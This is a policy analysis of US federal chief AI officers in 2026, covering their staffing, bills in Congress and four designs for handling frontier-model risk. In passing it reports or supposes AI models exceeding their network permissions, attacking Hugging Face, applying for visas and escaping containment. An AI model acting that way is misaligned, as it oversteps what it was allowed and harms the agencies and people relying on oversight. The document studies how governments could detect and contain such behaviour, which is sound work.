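Double posts began before the Trump administration. GovCIO Media's *The CAIOs Leading Responsible AI Development Across Government*, an earlier version of the roster, lists Ryan Higgins as both chief AI officer and acting chief information officer at Commerce. Whatever their advantages, double posts limit how much extra work an officer can take on. Five of the 18 named officers also manage their agency's data, and Deloitte's *The 2025 Federal CDO Survey* describes chief data officers adapting to staff cuts and reorganization in the data job itself.

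### The Council's missing chair

Gregory Barbaccia, who led the Council, left the government at the end of August 2026 and returned to Palantir. Besides holding his two government-wide titles, he had run GSA's Technology Transformation Services for a time, according to GSA's *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*.

GovCIO Media's tracker still listed the federal chief information officer as "Unknown" on September 24. Six days later, FedScoop's *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* (2026) reported, citing several unnamed sources, that the White House had picked Farmer, the Environmental Protection Agency's chief information officer. OMB did not immediately comment, but the report is credible because the EPA had already advertised Farmer's job and Barbaccia publicly welcomed the choice.

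Farmer would not automatically lead the Council. The sources described him as the next federal chief information officer and did not mention the AI title. The work may have gone back to OMB's director, Russell Vought, who also has to prepare the federal budget.

### Two studies of the officials

In October 2026, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers into their later careers and found that the post mostly reinforced the careers they already had. On this evidence, a data manager who becomes a chief AI officer will probably go on to another job in data management, and agencies cannot count on the post to turn managers into specialists on frontier models. The evidence is indirect, since people's next jobs depend on who is hiring as well as on what they have learned. The sample also shows that at least 27 people had held the post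 and left it within three years of Biden's order.

The other study, from June 2026, is more ambitious and less reliable. Denford and colleagues compared 17 people who sat on the Council under Biden with nine who sat on it under Trump. They took the names from Leadership Connect, a directory of officials, and added career details from LinkedIn and government websites. Biden's Council seemed broader to them, with members from science, health, law and budgeting, while Trump's leaned toward cybersecurity, data and operations. They reported that 89% of the Trump members had come from government jobs, compared with 19% of the Biden members.

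Those two percentages measure different things. The researchers coded Biden's members by their last role before they joined the Council, but Trump's members by their current role. Nearly everyone who currently sits on a federal council works for the government, so the 89% (eight of nine people) is almost no evidence of where they worked before. A fair comparison would use the previous jobs of both groups.

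There are problems with the lists too:

- Three people out of 16 would make 19%, but no number of people out of 17 would, so the calculation seems to have left someone out.
- The lists include two secretaries of state, Antony Blinken and Marco Rubio, and Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young. None of them was a chief AI officer.
- Mangala Kuppa and Vijay Sharma appear only in the Biden group, although both were still in charge of AI at their departments in October 2026.
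- Jonathan Mayer appears in the Trump group, although GovCIO Media has him leaving the Justice Department in early 2025.

Denford and colleagues may still be right about the general shift, since an administration in a hurry to adopt AI would want people who can get systems running. Officials with a background in cybersecurity would understand one of the main dangers of frontier models better than most of their predecessors, but people chosen for their ability to launch systems may have little practice at stopping them.

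### Advocates who must also say no

The White House recast the officers as "AI advocates" in April 2025 but still expected them to reduce risk. Under its fact sheet on the new memoranda, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, they promote "lower risk AI" and mitigate the risks of "higher-impact AI". This division is reasonable for most software, but it means the officers are supposed to encourage routine uses of even the most dangerous model.

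How agencies measure success adds to the pressure. They have to assess how mature their AI adoption is and publish a list of their AI uses every year, but no one publishes a list of the bad ideas an officer stopped. Denford and colleagues go further and call successful implementation "the primary yardstick" for chief AI officers under Trump. They inferred this from policy documents and officials' careers, not from performance reviews, so it is a plausible guess.

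An officer who promotes AI can still give a useful warning. Colleagues are more likely to believe an officer who has approved 40 uses and rejects the next one than an officer who objects to everything. They are also more likely to tell a helpful officer what they are using. Farmer said in June that employees who lack approved AI tools may turn to public ones, so supplying AI was partly a way for his agency to control it.

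Chief information officers offer the best precedent for combining the two jobs. For decades they have supplied agencies with technology and secured it, and the CIO Council's *CIO Handbook* covers their responsibilities for both IT investment and information security. If CIOs can buy a computer system and refuse to connect it, perhaps a chief AI officer can do the same with an AI model.

But chief information officers share responsibility for security with a senior information security officer in each agency, and CISA can order civilian agencies to fix a flaw even if their chief information officers disagree. M-25-21, by contrast, does not require a chief AI officer to have a specialist on dangerous capabilities, and no one outside the agency has to approve the officer's judgment. If the officer does not raise concerns about a troubling model, it may be no one else's job to do so.

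The two officials also face different consequences. If attackers steal personnel records, the agency suffers and its leaders know whom to blame. But an agency that licensed a frontier model may not suffer if a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital, and turning the model down would not have protected the hospital. An officer who raises this kind of danger annoys colleagues and gets very little in return.

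The precedent is much stronger when the danger is to the agency itself, as with a model that might exceed its permissions on the agency's network. In that case, the officer would share the blame for a disaster and could prevent one by limiting the model's access. The combination would probably work for this kind of risk if the security staff can report dangers independently.

The officer would still need some real power. Jules Polonetsky was chief privacy officer at the advertising company DoubleClick and then at AOL, where he had to protect people's data inside a business that wanted to use it. He argued in Axios' *A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs* (2024) that chief AI officers need proper tools, staff and authority, because otherwise such posts "can just be for show".

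### What frontier work would demand

Some of the work is secret. Because the government's test of models' hacking ability is classified, an officer without a security clearance might learn that a model had crossed the threshold but not what it had done. A few officers have presumably held clearances in earlier jobs. Hong previously ran data and AI for Homeland Security's intelligence office. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's officer in the October roster, had led Project Maven, a military AI program. Helena Fu, the deputy at Energy, worked on technology and national security at the White House. Someone who rose through data management at a civilian agency may never have needed a clearance, and each new officer could face a wait to get one.

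Officers would also need technical evaluators who can test a model, or at least spot the weaknesses in other people's tests. If each of the two dozen largest agencies hired five, at a total cost of $250,000 per person, the government would spend $30 million a year, three times CAISI's budget. The agencies would also compete for these people with CAISI, the developers and one another.

The government is not well placed to win that competition. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) criticizes burdensome hiring, uncompetitive pay and jobs with little prestige. The institute, which is sympathetic to the administration, wants to raise technical salaries and create a reserve of experts who could help the government while keeping their private careers.

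Agencies have also lost many of their staff. Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), began its work just after a wave of AI hiring. About a quarter of the government's AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. Many of the new employees were therefore still on probation in February 2025 and easy to dismiss. Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026) reported in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* that thousands of technologists have left the government.

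The administration requested a record $75.7 billion for civilian agencies' IT in fiscal year 2027, about $7.7 billion more than those agencies expected to spend in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August* (2026). A small fraction of the increase would pay for the evaluators, if agencies could find them and wanted to spend the money on them.

Access to developers may be the hardest thing to get. Unlike CAISI, a chief AI officer normally deals with a developer as a customer, once the model is already on sale. Developers would have good reason not to show an unreleased model to two dozen more agencies, since each would be another place it could leak from. Officers could far more easily read the results of tests that CAISI or the NSA had already run, if those bodies agreed to share them.

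## Ways to extend the post, and the objections

Whether chief AI officers could take on more duties depends on what those duties are. An officer might read a test result in an afternoon, but producing one takes a team of specialists. Members of Congress have proposed several changes to the post, none of which would put the officers in charge of frontier risk.

### The argument for extension

A supporter of extending the post could argue from four premises:

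1. Every agency already has a chief AI officer.
2. Frontier risk affects the missions of many agencies.
3. No other network connects those agencies.
4. Wider duties for the officers would reduce the risk.

Every agency has a chief AI officer, at least on paper, so the government would not have to create dozens of new posts. But some of these officers are hard to identify, so an urgent warning addressed to "the chief AI officer" might reach nobody at their agencies.

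Frontier risk affects many agencies, but that does not determine which official in each one should prepare for it. Health and Human Services would have to deal with an epidemic, the Treasury with an attack on the banks, and Agriculture with a disease designed to kill cattle. A war would affect most agencies too, but we don't expect their data managers to plan for one.

The premise about networks is false as stated, because chief information officers have their own council, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, can send binding directives to every civilian agency, including small ones without a seat on the Chief AI Officer Council. A narrower and more plausible claim is that the chief AI officers are the only network whose members have the job of knowing which AI each agency uses and what for. Somebody will need that information quickly if a model turns out to be dangerous.

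The argument mostly depends on whether wider duties would reduce the risk. An officer can make a model less dangerous to the agency by limiting its network access, but has no influence over what the model does for the developer's other customers. A duty to consider those other uses, without any power over the developer, would mainly produce reports and do little to reduce the risk.

Giving the officers wider duties could do harm. If dozens of officials were responsible for frontier models, each might assume that another had already warned the developer. The extra work would also take time from the officers' current duties, and agencies are already behind on that work.

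The argument therefore supports giving officers more responsibility for the models on their own agencies' systems and better information about those models, but not asking them to supervise OpenAI or Google.

### What the present rules already allow

An officer who wanted to do more could start now. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 makes the officer the agency head's senior adviser on AI, with a place in the agency's "executive decision-making forums". The memorandum does not govern AI outside the government, but it does not prevent an officer from telling a cabinet secretary that a new model could help someone attack the department.

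The AI governance boards at the largest agencies can also consult outside experts, so a board could invite CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to explain what a model can do.

Another basis for extending the post is the memorandum's list of things that can make an agency's use of AI risky, which includes outputs that "lower the barrier for people to take intentional and harmful actions". If an agency put a chatbot on its public website, the officer could cite this passage and ask whether the chatbot would help a visitor make a poison. The passage covers only risks from the agency's own use, so it would not apply to the same model on the developer's website.

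The Council is another way to extend the post, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has a seat on it. The chair could also add agencies that work on frontier models.

All of this is optional. An officer who never mentions frontier risk to anyone has not broken any rule.

### Bills on the post

The main proposal to put the post in statute is the AI LEAD Act. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (2023), three months before Biden's executive order. It would have required every agency to have a chief AI officer and OMB to set up a council. MeriTalk, a trade publication, names Republican John Cornyn as Peters' partner on the Senate bill. Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, and Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, later introduced a House version. Neither version became law.

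The sponsors were thinking about agencies' own AI. Connolly wanted "dedicated leadership" to manage the disruption AI might cause, and Garbarino told FedScoop that the bill would go a long way toward reducing risks and making the most of opportunities. Peters' text has the officer write a risk management plan, but the plan covers "agency-specific use cases".

Two details of Peters' bill would still have mattered for frontier risk. The officer would have chaired the agency's AI governance board, whereas M-25-21 makes the officer vice-chair. The officer would also have performed "other functions relating to artificial intelligence" that OMB's director or the agency's head assigned, so an administration could have added duties on frontier models without going back to Congress.

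Peters followed it in June 2024 with the PREPARED for AI Act, which he introduced with Republican Thom Tillis. The bill would have written the officers' role into law and made them responsible for evaluating high-risk uses of AI before deployment. OMB would have had to write procedures for reporting "adverse outcomes" from AI that agencies bought or used. The officers would also have sent the Council a yearly report on the obstacles they met in testing AI.

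Supporters of the PREPARED for AI Act included the Center for Democracy & Technology, the engineers' association IEEE-USA and IBM's federal technology business, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The committee approved the bill by eight votes to three in July 2024. The U.S. Senate report on the bill shows that no Republican on the committee voted for it, despite Tillis' sponsorship. The *PREPARED for AI Act* page in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, now lists the bill as defunct.

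The most recent proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), goes further. The bill, which Ted Lieu introduced in April, would write both the officers and the Council into law. The Council would monitor the capabilities of the AI that agencies use, review systems already in use for potential harm, and improve agencies' ability to "intervene in crisis". It would also recommend limits on the government's use of AI and on "the capabilities of artificial intelligence".

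Those phrases could cover frontier models, though the bill leaves a lot unspecified. Its definitions for this part omit "crisis", which could mean an escaped model or a benefits system that has stopped working. The American Institute of Physics page *American Leadership in AI Act of 2026* lists three Democratic cosponsors and one Republican cosponsor alongside Lieu, and records no action after the bill's introduction.

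### Design A: every officer takes on frontier risk in full

Under the most ambitious design, every chief AI officer would assess frontier models, decide which were too dangerous, and press developers to fix them. No published proposal calls for this, but it is a useful comparison because people might expect it from the officers' title.

A president could order the officers to assess models. A revised OMB memorandum would be a weak basis for these assessments, since the laws behind it concern agencies' own AI. Only Congress could make developers answer to the officers.

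The design would have many more people looking for danger, in departments whose expertise ranges from vaccines to air traffic. Some of them might notice a problem that CAISI's small staff missed.

The strongest objection is that most officers could not do the work, and those who could would duplicate one another's work and might make conflicting demands of developers.

A defender could reply that duplication helps protect testing from political pressure, because an administration would find it harder to silence two dozen testers than one. This reply has some force, but all the officers work for the same president, and OMB writes the rules for all of them. If independence is the goal, Congress could more easily require one good laboratory to publish its results.

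The officers could avoid duplicating CAISI's tests by relying on the results. That would be a much better use of the officers, but they would no longer be taking on frontier risk in full.

### Design B: each officer studies the threat to the agency's mission

Under a narrower design, each officer would assess how frontier models change the threats that their agency exists to deal with. At Health and Human Services, the officer might ask which steps in making a dangerous virus are now easier with a model's help, and whether the department's plans assume that those steps are hard. At the Treasury, the officer might ask whether banks can fix flaws in their software as fast as a model can find them.

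No bill gives this job to chief AI officers. The closest precedent is Biden's 2023 order, which required the heads of agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess AI's risks to their sectors within 90 days and then every year. That duty ended when Trump revoked the order. The precedent shows that agencies can do such assessments, and that the order's drafters did not think agencies needed a chief AI officer to do them.

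This would be the easiest design to start. An agency head can ask a senior adviser for advice. To get an assessment from every agency, a president could issue an executive order. That would be a safer basis than an OMB memorandum because the subject is AI that other people use. No new statute would be needed unless the assessments led to new rules for companies.

One could object that departments already employ people who know far more about these threats than a chief AI officer does. Health and Human Services, for example, has epidemiologists, and an officer who spends most of the week on office software can add little to what they know about viruses.

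But epidemiologists' knowledge of what AI models can do could be a year out of date. The officer would find out what the latest models can do and tell them. I don't expect every officer to do this well, and the officer and the department's own experts should share responsibility for the assessment.

Getting the evidence is a more serious difficulty. The government's voluntary tests measure only hacking, so the Treasury's officer could ask for results that bear directly on banks. But the officer at Health and Human Services would have to rely on developers' own reports and whatever CAISI was willing to share about biology. The design would therefore work best for hacking, the danger that already gets the most attention.

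### Design C: the Council passes on warnings

In the third design, the Council would receive test results and incident notices, send them to its members, and pass on orders to stop using a model. Nobody has proposed exactly this, but Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act comes closest, because it would have the Council monitor capabilities and help agencies in a crisis. It would also let the Council "oversee compliance" with government-wide requirements instead of only coordinating agencies.

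OMB could do most of this with a revised memorandum, since the design concerns AI that agencies use and OMB already chairs the Council. The memorandum could require officers to reassess a model's access whenever they receive a serious test result, even if the agency uses the model only for routine work. An executive order would help get results from the National Security Agency (NSA), which does not take instructions from OMB about sharing classified tests. A statute would make the arrangement last beyond April 2030, when the Council is due to end.

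The Council would give people who test models a regular way to reach the people who use them, which agencies now lack. It could also help when an agency is not a customer. If the Council had circulated a notice about the Anthropic model that applied for visas, other agencies with public application forms could have checked theirs for applications from AI models.

The obvious objection is that CISA can already order civilian agencies to protect their systems. On December 13, 2020, it told them to disconnect SolarWinds Orion, a network management program that hackers had compromised, and to report back by noon the next day. Sending such an order through the Council, a group of AI managers that does not handle emergencies, would only slow it down.

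This objection is right about orders, which should continue to come from CISA or OMB, but it is less convincing about information. A security team ordered to disconnect a model first has to find it, and the chief AI officer should know where it is, even though it may be inside a product with a different name.

In practice the officer might not know either, since the yearly inventory may not identify the model behind a product. A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would help with this. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards that include a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" and tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. CISA would help ensure that civilian agencies applied the standards.

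The Council would also have to handle secrets. Developers might report fewer incidents if every notice went to more than 20 departments. A short unclassified warning would often be enough, because an officer can cut off a model's access to personnel files without knowing exactly how it broke into a test network.

### Design D: a separate office holds frontier risk

The fourth design would leave the post alone and make someone else responsible for frontier models. This is roughly the present arrangement, but with one office in place of several. Most of the proposals from 2026 would strengthen this side of the government:

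- **A permanent CAISI.** Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to put the center in law, and the House Science Committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
- **Rules for developers.** Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It begins with a title on governing frontier AI, and the Congressional Research Service says it outlines security testing of frontier models. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.
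- **A risk board.** Bill text on Senator Mark Warner's U.S. Senate (2026) website would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The heads of CISA, the NSA, the Treasury and the standards institute would each choose at least one member, and outside experts would join them.
- **Emergency powers.** Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model that could cause catastrophic harm.
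- **A review board.** A bipartisan bill from November would create a board for cyber and AI incidents, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for federal AI agents.

Lieu has done more than any other member of Congress to expand the role of chief AI officers, but he evidently does not see them as the people to stop a dangerous model. In April he proposed making the officers permanent. Three months later, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, he proposed giving Homeland Security powers over developers. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) adds that the department would consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

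A president can create an office and staff it, but only a statute could give it the power to inspect developers or shut down their models. Not every bill in this group would grant those powers. Lieu's April bill would establish CAISI for six years, with $10 million for 2027, but would give it no new enforcement authority and no right to demand data from companies. It would also bar other agencies from using information that companies share with CAISI to regulate those companies.

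A single office would add expertise and make clear who is responsible. It could also ask companies about things their customers don't see. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A chief AI officer at the Labor Department would have no way to check how companies use AI to develop models or how they contain them.

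The main objection is that a separate office would understand models but not agencies. It might know that a model tends to exceed its permissions, but not that the Interior Department had just given the model access to a file server. The department's chief AI officer would know about the access but not the tendency.

Legally requiring the office to warn CISA and the officers about any serious result would solve much of this problem, because each side could then do the part it understands. The third and fourth designs would therefore work well together.

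Getting a bill through Congress may be harder. At the start of August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills, listed only one that had been enacted, on sexually exploitative images. In September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The president seems much more likely to sign a bill that makes CAISI permanent than one that lets an official shut down a company's best product.

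### One test result under each design

Suppose CAISI finds that a model already used by ten civilian agencies can break into well-defended networks without human help. Eight of the agencies only let it draft and summarize text, while the other two let it act on their networks. Two of the ten agencies are too small to have a seat on the Council.

The table compares what might happen. The times are rough estimates and assume that the people with the result share it promptly.

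| Arrangement | Who learns of the result | Who may act | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | The developer and CAISI; CISA if the NSA considers the model for its list of covered models; officers only by chance | CISA and the agencies' own officials | A day or two after CISA learns |
| A: full responsibility | All ten officers | Each officer, within one agency; all of them against the developer if Congress allowed it | The same day at some agencies, weeks at others |
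| B: threats to the mission | Officers, and the experts they work with | Agency heads and regulators | Weeks |
| C: warnings through the Council | Officers at the eight agencies with seats; the other two if the Council includes them | Officers can limit access; CISA or OMB can order all ten to do so | One to three days |
| D: a separate office | The office, and anyone it has to tell | The office, against the developer, if it has emergency powers | Hours with those powers; otherwise as long as the developer takes to agree |

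Under the current rules, a lot depends on whether CISA learns about the model. It would if the NSA were deciding whether to cover the model, but a CAISI test does not automatically start that process. Once CISA knows, it could probably treat the model as a security risk and issue a directive. The directive would go mainly to security staff, so at some agencies the chief AI officer might hear about it last.

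If each officer had full responsibility, the ten agencies could each decide differently. One might ban the model even for drafting letters, while another might keep it on the network because its officer trusted the developer. If the NSA had classified the details, an officer without a security clearance might wait weeks to see them.

Officers who studied threats to their agencies' missions would be slow to disconnect anything, but they would think about people whom officers under the other designs might forget. The Treasury could warn banks that attackers might soon have the same abilities, and Health and Human Services could warn hospitals. Those warnings would be useful even if no agency had bought the model.

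If the Council passed on warnings, officers could quickly separate the two dangerous uses from the eight routine ones. The two agencies could cut off the model's network access on Tuesday and keep using it to draft text. This is the most proportionate response in the table, but it depends on accurate inventories and on agencies reading the Council's emails. The smaller agencies would need CISA's directive or a place on the mailing list.

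A separate office with emergency powers could act faster than anyone else. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security might order the developer to suspend the model. All ten agencies would lose it at once, and so would every company using it to find and repair flaws in its own software. Officials would have to decide within hours whether the danger justified that. Such a decision can cause a lot of argument when the government has not published its criteria, as Commerce's withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed.

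Issuing an order is also much quicker than carrying it out, as the Pentagon's slow move away from Claude showed. An agency that relies on the model for important work would need a replacement.

Disconnecting the model would not protect the ten agencies from an outside attacker who used it against them. Every agency, including any that had never used the model, would have to fix its own weaknesses. CISA and the agencies' security staff would still do most of that work under all four designs.
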